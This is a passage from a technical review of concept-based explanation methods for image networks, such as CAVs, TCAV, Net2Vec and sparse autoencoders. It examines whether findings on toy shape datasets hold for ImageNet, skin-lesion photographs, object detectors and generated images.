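Designers can make a toy dataset harder by adding objects, letting shapes overlap or covering parts of them. A class rule that requires binding, which means matching each property to the right object, also makes the task harder, but it doesn't necessarily make the individual concepts harder to find. If every object in the positive probe images is red, "red" is as easy to detect as before. A harder probe set would contrast images of a striped triangle and a plain square with images of a plain triangle and a striped square. Both kinds contain stripes and a triangle, so detecting those separately isn't enough to tell them apart.

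Researchers can also test non-linear concepts. Suppose an image contains two objects of equal size, each equally likely to be red or blue, and the concept is "same colour". A linear classifier that uses only the total amounts of red and blue can be right at most 75% of the time. For example, a classifier that answers "same" only when both objects are red reaches 75%, because it is wrong only when both are blue. An untrained network might allow higher accuracy because its random layers are non-linear, so researchers would still have to measure the baseline instead of assuming it is 50%. Lampinen and colleagues asked questions of this kind about their images with three objects, and found that networks represented such relations less strongly than basic properties.

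If harder concepts lower the network's accuracy, the correct explanation becomes less certain. A useful dataset would therefore include concepts of varying difficulty that the network can still learn almost perfectly.

Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining untrained networks to predict, with little computation, which features a network might use. Dataset designers could run the same check before training a network. If probes already detect "red" perfectly, designers could keep that concept for catching errors and add one such as "same colour", for which probe accuracy has room to improve.

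## Do results on toy images hold for large networks and photographs?

When a method moves from a toy dataset to a practical application, the images usually change from drawings to photographs, the network gets larger, and the concepts become more numerous and less distinct. If the method then stops working, it is hard to tell which change was responsible, so studies that keep one or two of these things fixed are especially useful.

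Some toy results don't need this kind of check. The proof that CAVs from two layers can't have exactly the same effect relies on non-linear functions such as the ReLU, so it also holds for networks trained on photographs. But most findings on Elements are measurements, which could depend on the drawings.

### Elements, ImageNet and skin lesions

Nicolson and colleagues repeated many of their tests on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. For that network, they fitted CAVs for 12 medical concepts and three possible confounders: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. The confounders have nothing to do with the disease, but a network could use them as shortcuts if they appear more often with one diagnosis.

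| Finding on Elements | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV scores can conflict between layers | Yes | Yes for rulers, but many medical concepts had consistent scores |
| Mutually exclusive concepts have opposing CAVs | Similarities were less clear-cut | No, when the two concepts shared negative images |
| Concepts that go together have similar CAVs | Yes, for example "field" and "grass" | Not tested directly |
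| A CAV can depend on where the concept appears | Yes | Yes |
| Probes detect the concepts easily | Yes for stripes (above 96%) | 80–90% for confounders, 60–75% for medical concepts |

Conflicts between layers seem slightly less common on ImageNet. The average layer consistency score was 0.868 on ImageNet and 0.841 on Elements. About 14% of the ImageNet combinations scored 0.5 or less, compared with 23% on Elements. The share that scored 0 was 2.1% on ImageNet and 5.5% on Elements.

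These figures aren't directly comparable. The Elements average covers all 690 combinations of concept and class, while the ImageNet average covers only 96, from 16 concepts and six classes that the researchers picked. The ImageNet score also draws on eight layers. If each layer fell on either side at random, the average would be about 0.27, compared with 0.375 for four layers, which makes the ImageNet score of 0.868 a little more impressive. But each block of a ResNet adds to the output of the block before it, so neighbouring layers are likely to agree anyway.

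Results for stripes on ImageNet conflicted between layers, much like those for "cross" on Elements. Probes detected stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested. In the last of these layers, a step towards stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", but results from earlier layers suggested that the network wasn't sensitive to stripes for these classes. On Elements, the class rule showed which layer was probably misleading. ImageNet has no such rule, and common sense is a poor substitute, because although leopards have spots, stripes could still make a leopard more likely than a car wheel.

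To see what the CAVs represented, Nicolson and colleagues generated images that matched each CAV as closely as possible. For "car", the early layers produced box-like shapes and the later ones recognisable sections of cars. This supports their suggestion that CAVs from different layers capture different aspects of a concept. A car has more aspects than a flat colour, so the problem could be worse for complex concepts, although the consistency scores don't show this.

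The position results also held for photographs, but the test was less controlled. The researchers couldn't move objects in photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges of the probe images. For some classes, including "anemone fish", one version of a concept had a TCAV score above the random level and the other had a score below it. Greying out part of a photograph also removes everything else there, whereas in Elements the researchers could place the concept on one side and still fill the image with ordinary objects.

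In the skin-lesion network, the CAVs for dark corners had large spatial norms in the corners, as they should, but mainly in the earlier layers. The CAVs for dark borders had large norms only along the top. Randomly flipping the probe images improved probe accuracy, but the norms remained lopsided.

### Opposites that look alike

On Elements, the CAVs for red and blue pointed in partly opposite directions, but Nicolson and colleagues doubt that this pattern would appear in photographs. The earlier formula gives a cosine of only −0.01 for two of 101 equally common alternatives.

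On ImageNet, the CAVs most similar to "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Hedges have little to do with sidewalks, but many of the hedge photographs in the probe set also showed a path or road. As with the red triangles in Elements, the similarity may come from the probe images rather than the network.

Skin lesions provide a more direct test because some of the medical concepts are opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (patterns of visible blood vessels). When the negative images were lesions without any such structures, the CAVs for these two concepts had a cosine of 0.11, while "regular" had a zero or negative cosine with every other concept. The concept most similar to "regular" was therefore its opposite. This pattern disappeared with random negative images, so the researchers suspect that the shared negative images caused it. They conclude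 that these CAVs don't represent the concepts on their labels.

A small example shows how much the negative images can matter. Suppose one activation is 2 if there are vascular structures and 0 if there are none, and another is 1 for regular structures and −1 for irregular ones:

| Image | Activations |
|---|---|
| No structures | (0, 0) |
| Regular structures | (2, 1) |
| Irregular structures | (2, −1) |

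If the negatives are images without structures, the differences of means are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine is 0.6. If the negatives are an even mixture of all three types, their mean is (4/3, 0), so the differences are (2/3, 1) and (2/3, −1), and their cosine is about −0.38. The concepts can therefore look similar or opposed depending on the choice of negatives, even though the activations are the same.

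In this example, the first pair of vectors compares regular or irregular structures with no structures, so both vectors include the presence of structures. That isn't exactly wrong, but a researcher who wants to know whether regularity matters should compare regular structures with irregular ones. This lesson does carry over from toy images, where the choice of negative examples also determines what a CAV for "red" means.

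Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful TCAV scores. Yet many of the scores were consistent across layers, and irregular or atypical features raised the score for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. The scores were also similar with either set of negatives, even though probes fitted with random negatives were often little better than guessing. Agreement between layers, including the high average on ImageNet, is therefore weak evidence that a score is correct.

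The scores for the confounders were less consistent, although their probes were more accurate. According to the scores, a ruler made a diagnosis of melanoma more likely at one layer and less likely at another, even though the probe accuracies at those layers differed by less than one percentage point. This is the same failure as with "cross", but here the answer matters to patients.

### Larger networks

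Only two of the methods covered in Schwalbe's 2022 review had been applied to complex tasks such as object detection, in which a network must find and name every object in an image. One of the two is from *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021). Schwalbe had to rework Net2Vec, a method from 2018, before using it on Mask R-CNN, a large detector.

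Net2Vec finds the pixels that show a concept. It computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations at each position, and the weights serve as the concept vector. It then enlarges the map of these sums to the size of the image and marks the concept wherever the value exceeds a threshold.

One problem was that Net2Vec needs a lot of memory. It first keeps only the strongest 0.5% of activations, which means loading the activations for the whole dataset at once. A layer with 256 maps of 100 by 100 positions produces 2.56 million activations per image. For the 118,287 training images in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, that would take about 600 gigabytes at two bytes per activation. Schwalbe found that skipping this filtering made no noticeable difference to the results.

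The other problem was low accuracy. Net2Vec measured accuracy by set IoU, the overlap measure described earlier but with the areas added up over all images before dividing. It reported values below 0.05 for object parts, and Schwalbe confirmed this. A method that marks every pixel can do as well. For example, if hands cover 4% of all pixels, it gets a set IoU of 0.04.

She fixed this by training the concept vectors differently. She used an objective that directly rewards overlap, switched to the Adam optimiser, cut the batch size from 64 images to 8, and made the learning rate ten times higher. These changes considerably improved the results for object parts, and the masks for Mask R-CNN clearly followed people's bodies.

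Schwalbe tested the old and new settings on AlexNet and VGG16, which are much simpler than Mask R-CNN, and the old settings did badly there too. The low accuracy therefore came from small concepts and poor training settings, not the size of the network, while the memory problem came from the larger network and dataset. If she had tried the original method only on Mask R-CNN, she could easily have blamed the network for both problems.

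With the new settings, body parts were easier to find in Mask R-CNN than in AlexNet or VGG16, which did poorly on hands and feet. Network size may not be the only reason. Mask R-CNN had been trained on COCO, which also supplied the concept images, while the other two had been trained on ImageNet. Mask R-CNN also received larger images, at 400 by 400 pixels instead of 224 by 224.

Objects also vary more in size in photographs than in toy images, but the networks Schwalbe tested seem to represent small and large body parts in much the same way. In Elements, the largest objects are less than twice as wide as the smallest. The people in Schwalbe's main tests ranged from about a fifth of the image's size to a third larger than the image, with the largest only partly visible. She fitted separate concept vectors for three ranges of size and compared them with vectors fitted to all sizes. In the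 best layers, the cosines were above 0.7, and the vectors for distant people differed most. Fitting a vector to only one size sometimes made it worse even at finding body parts of that size.

Schwalbe's results also give reason for caution about advice based on simple images. Earlier experiments on letters in traffic signs had suggested that Net2Vec should use a larger window around each position, since a single position might reveal only texture. For body parts in AlexNet and VGG16, larger windows helped somewhat but rarely changed which layer was best, and she concluded that they weren't necessary.

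### Stability in object detectors

In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) studied whether repeated fits give the same CAV. They tested three object detectors and three classifiers, fitting each CAV 15 times with 80 images per concept. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the 15 CAVs multiplied by a measure of how well the CAVs distinguish the concept from the other concepts.

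In YOLOv5, one of the detectors, the average cosine between full CAVs ranged from 0.35 to 0.71, depending on the layer. Averaging the activations over all positions before fitting raised it to between 0.86 and 0.98, probably because this leaves far fewer numbers to fit. For example, a layer with 256 maps of 20 by 20 positions has 102,400 activations but only 256 averages.

Classifiers had the same problem to a lesser degree. In ResNet-50, the cosines were 0.62 to 0.75 for full CAVs and 0.87 to 0.97 for averaged ones. With averaged CAVs, the best stability scores were similar for the two kinds of network, at 0.91 for the detector SSD and 0.90 for ResNet-50.

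The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network, because the concepts differed as well. Mikriukov and colleagues used photographs of stripes, zigzags and dots for the classifiers, but for the detectors they cut heads, torsos and legs out of photographs and pasted them onto random noise. The detector images fall between toy images and photographs, since they show real body parts on artificial backgrounds. A CAV that reliably separates heads from legs on noise might do worse on photographs of a crowded street.

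Averaging over positions also discards location, so the CAV can no longer distinguish left from right. The best choice depends on whether position is part of the question. Some later methods average despite this limitation, including the probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues and *Visual-TCAV*.

Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 images per concept, because using up to 80 usually brought little further improvement. They also advise smoothing the gradients in early layers by averaging them over many slightly noisy copies of the image, because small changes to an image can alter a concept's apparent influence in those layers.

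Researchers now often apply concept analysis to large pretrained networks. The sparse autoencoder studies described earlier used networks such as DINOv2 and CLIP. Network size is therefore less of a practical barrier than it was in 2021, but it is still unclear whether the concepts found in these networks are correct.

### Real pictures and generated pictures

*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* comes close to isolating the effect of the images. The researchers kept the networks and concepts the same and changed only whether the probe images were real or generated. They collected real pictures of 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, had three image generators make 200 pictures of each, and fitted CAVs in four networks trained on ImageNet.

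The average cosine between the CAVs from real and generated pictures was 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator. The researchers regard this as only partial agreement, but it is much closer than the agreement Ramaswamy and colleagues found between CAVs from two collections of real photographs, where the average cosine was below 0.1.

Differences in method explain at least some of the gap. Here the CAVs were differences of means, averaged over positions, and the real and generated versions shared negative images. As the skin-lesion example shows, shared negatives can make two vectors more similar. A fairer baseline would compare CAVs fitted in the same way to two independent sets of real pictures.

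The results also varied a lot between concepts. For "chequered", the average cosine was 0.22 with a generator called Flux and 0.66 with Stable Diffusion. For "cloister", Flux reached 0.85 and GPT-Image-1 only 0.39, but for "steeple" GPT-Image-1 was the best of the three. A generator that works well for one concept may therefore work poorly for another, even a simple pattern.

Generated pictures were also too alike. The average CLIP similarity between pictures of the same concept was 0.74 for real pictures and 0.86 to 0.91 for generated ones. CAVs fitted to different subsets of the generated pictures were also more similar to each other than those fitted to real pictures, so a researcher who looked only at stability would prefer the generated pictures, even though they show less of the concept's natural variety. The same risk applies to drawn images, which can be even more uniform.

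The researchers then removed concepts from photographs, for example by using an image editor to erase the grass from pictures of golf balls. Removing a concept should lower its importance for the class. The importance fell by 0.031 on average with CAVs from real pictures, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with CAVs from generated ones. The results varied widely and most changes were near zero, but CAVs from generated pictures seem to respond less to the concept itself.

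These pictures were all meant to look realistic. The gap between flat shapes and photographs is probably larger, so a CAV fitted to drawings of stripes may be a poor guide to how a network processes a zebra's stripes.

### Photographs with one thing changed

Some researchers try to combine real images with a known answer. In the BIM benchmark (also called BAM), Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs into scenes such as bedrooms. But Nicolson and colleagues argue that real images leave the relationship between concepts and classes unclear.

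This objection seems too strong for the pasted object itself, since Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of an object pasted into photographs of bathrooms and showers. It does hold for the rest of the scene. Nobody knows how much the network relies on a bed or a window, or whether it treats a dog differently because the dog is floating above the carpet.

Schwalbe's review describes Picasso, a 2020 dataset of altered portraits. Its makers erased the eyes, noses and mouths and pasted in features from other portraits. A face is "valid" if the features are in their natural positions and "invalid" if they aren't, for example if an eye and the nose have swapped places. Both classes contain pasted eyes, noses and mouths, so a network can't tell the classes apart by detecting signs of editing, or by detecting the features without regard to position. This is similar to the binding problem in Elements,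 but with real skin and lighting.

Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change single properties of photographs. Their synCUB dataset has 2,933 pairs of bird images in which, for example, a plain breast becomes spotted while the pose and background stay the same. The 2,534 pairs in synCOCO show everyday scenes with and without one kind of object.

They used the pairs to test sparse autoencoders. They first matched each concept to up to three features using ordinary labelled photographs, then checked whether those features responded to the edit. Their score is

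response = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Here Δ(added) is the change in the share of images where at least one of the added concept's features is active, and Δ(removed) is the same for the removed concept. Suppose the features for "spotted" are active in 20% of the original images and 80% of the edited ones, while those for "plain" fall from 70% to 30%. The score is then 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, out of a maximum of 2. Nothing is added in synCOCO, so its maximum is 1.

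When a program draws shapes, the exact change between images is known, but an image generator can make mistakes. For synCOCO, the researchers checked every pair by hand and rejected 36% of those that an automatic check had accepted, mostly because part of the object remained. For synCUB, they mainly checked pairs that the automatic check had flagged. They later rejected 10.7% of a sample of the unflagged pairs, so roughly a tenth of all unflagged pairs may be faulty.

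These errors make some results harder to interpret. Features matched to concepts the edit was not meant to change still changed in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. Either the features respond to more than their concept, or the edits changed more than intended. With drawn images, only the first explanation would be possible.

### Does the ranking of methods stay the same?

None of these studies ranked the same methods on drawn images and on photographs with known answers. Klotz and colleagues came closest, comparing four sparse autoencoder designs, each with between 128 and 4,096 features, on birds and on everyday scenes.

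On the bird images, autoencoders whose features matched the labels better also tended to respond better to the edits. On the everyday scenes, the two were almost unrelated. When the researchers allowed only one feature per concept, the relationship was negative. Larger autoencoders kept matching the labels better, but beyond about 1,000 features most designs responded less well to the edits. Choosing an autoencoder by how well it matched the labels would therefore have worked reasonably well for birds but poorly for everyday scenes.

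The ranking also depended on the network. The Matryoshka design learns nested lists of features, with short lists inside longer ones. On the bird images, it responded best to the edits at the largest sizes with activations from DINOv2, but at a much smaller size with activations from CLIP.

One existing measure of interpretability barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones on images of birds, but did distinguish them on everyday scenes.

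The rankings changed between the bird test and the everyday-scene test, although both use photographs. The tests differ in more than difficulty, since the first changes a detail and the second removes a whole object. Still, a ranking from flat shapes is unlikely to be more dependable.

### When the labels are vague

Concepts in photographs are often less clearly defined than "red" or "triangle". The autoencoder features that Klotz and colleagues matched to "orange upperparts" responded most strongly to birds with orange plumage, but on three of the top four birds the orange was on the underside. The features detected the colour but not where it was on the bird. Toy images can test for a similar error, such as confusing a striped triangle with a plain triangle beside a striped square.

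Other problems are harder to reproduce with drawings. The feature matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Balls and tennis courts appear together for many reasons, and it isn't obvious how much of a court should count towards the concept. Some features for "striped breast" seemed to respond correctly to images that were mislabelled. For "purple underparts", which is rare in the dataset, none of the four images that produced the strongest response showed the concept.

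Designers of toy datasets could imitate some of this by mislabelling some images or making certain concepts rare. They would know which labels were wrong, so they could measure how much each kind of problem harms a method. They can't easily imitate disagreement about what a word means. Two doctors may disagree about whether a pattern of blood vessels is irregular, and then there may be no single correct answer for a CAV to match.

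### Does failure count for more than success?

The usual argument is that failure on easy images counts heavily against a method, while success counts only a little in its favour. Whether this is true depends on how often good methods (those that work on photographs) and poor methods pass the test. The table shows how a result should change the odds that a method is good, for three made-up tests.

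| Good methods that pass | Poor methods that pass | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.75 |

In the first row, which is the usual argument, a method with a 50% chance of being good before the test would have a 61% chance after passing and an 11% chance after failing. In the second row, the test is hard enough that few poor methods pass, so a pass is also strong evidence. In the third row, good methods often fail because the toy images don't suit them, and both results are weak evidence.

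Some evidence supports the first row. Conflicts between layers and misleading similarities between CAVs appeared on Elements and again in photographs. Success carried over less well, as probes easily detected the shapes in Elements but often struggled with medical concepts. These examples come mostly from one group of researchers and one type of method, so we can't use them to work out what the percentages should be.

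The third row matters when a method relies on something that drawings lack. TextCAVs, which builds concept vectors from written descriptions, would almost certainly fail on the invented patterns in FLUENT's dataset, because names like "Alorn" have no meaning in the ordinary text its model was trained on. That failure would not show how well the method finds stripes on a zebra.

Sometimes the test itself is flawed, as with the circular masks in SCDB or the weakly correlated dSprites concepts that Raman and colleagues used.

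Toy images can also favour a method. SCDB images have a black background, so when researchers cover patches with black squares, the squares stand out less than they would on a photograph. Success on SCDB is therefore weaker evidence that the method works on photographs.

Researchers can often check whether flat shapes cause a method to fail. For example, ACE's poor score on the 15-shape dataset hardly improved when Yeh and colleagues replaced its segments with square patches, so segmentation explains little of the failure. Another check would keep the shapes and class rule but fill the shapes with photographed textures. If ACE then found most of the five shapes, its failure on flat colours would be a poor reason to reject it for photographs.
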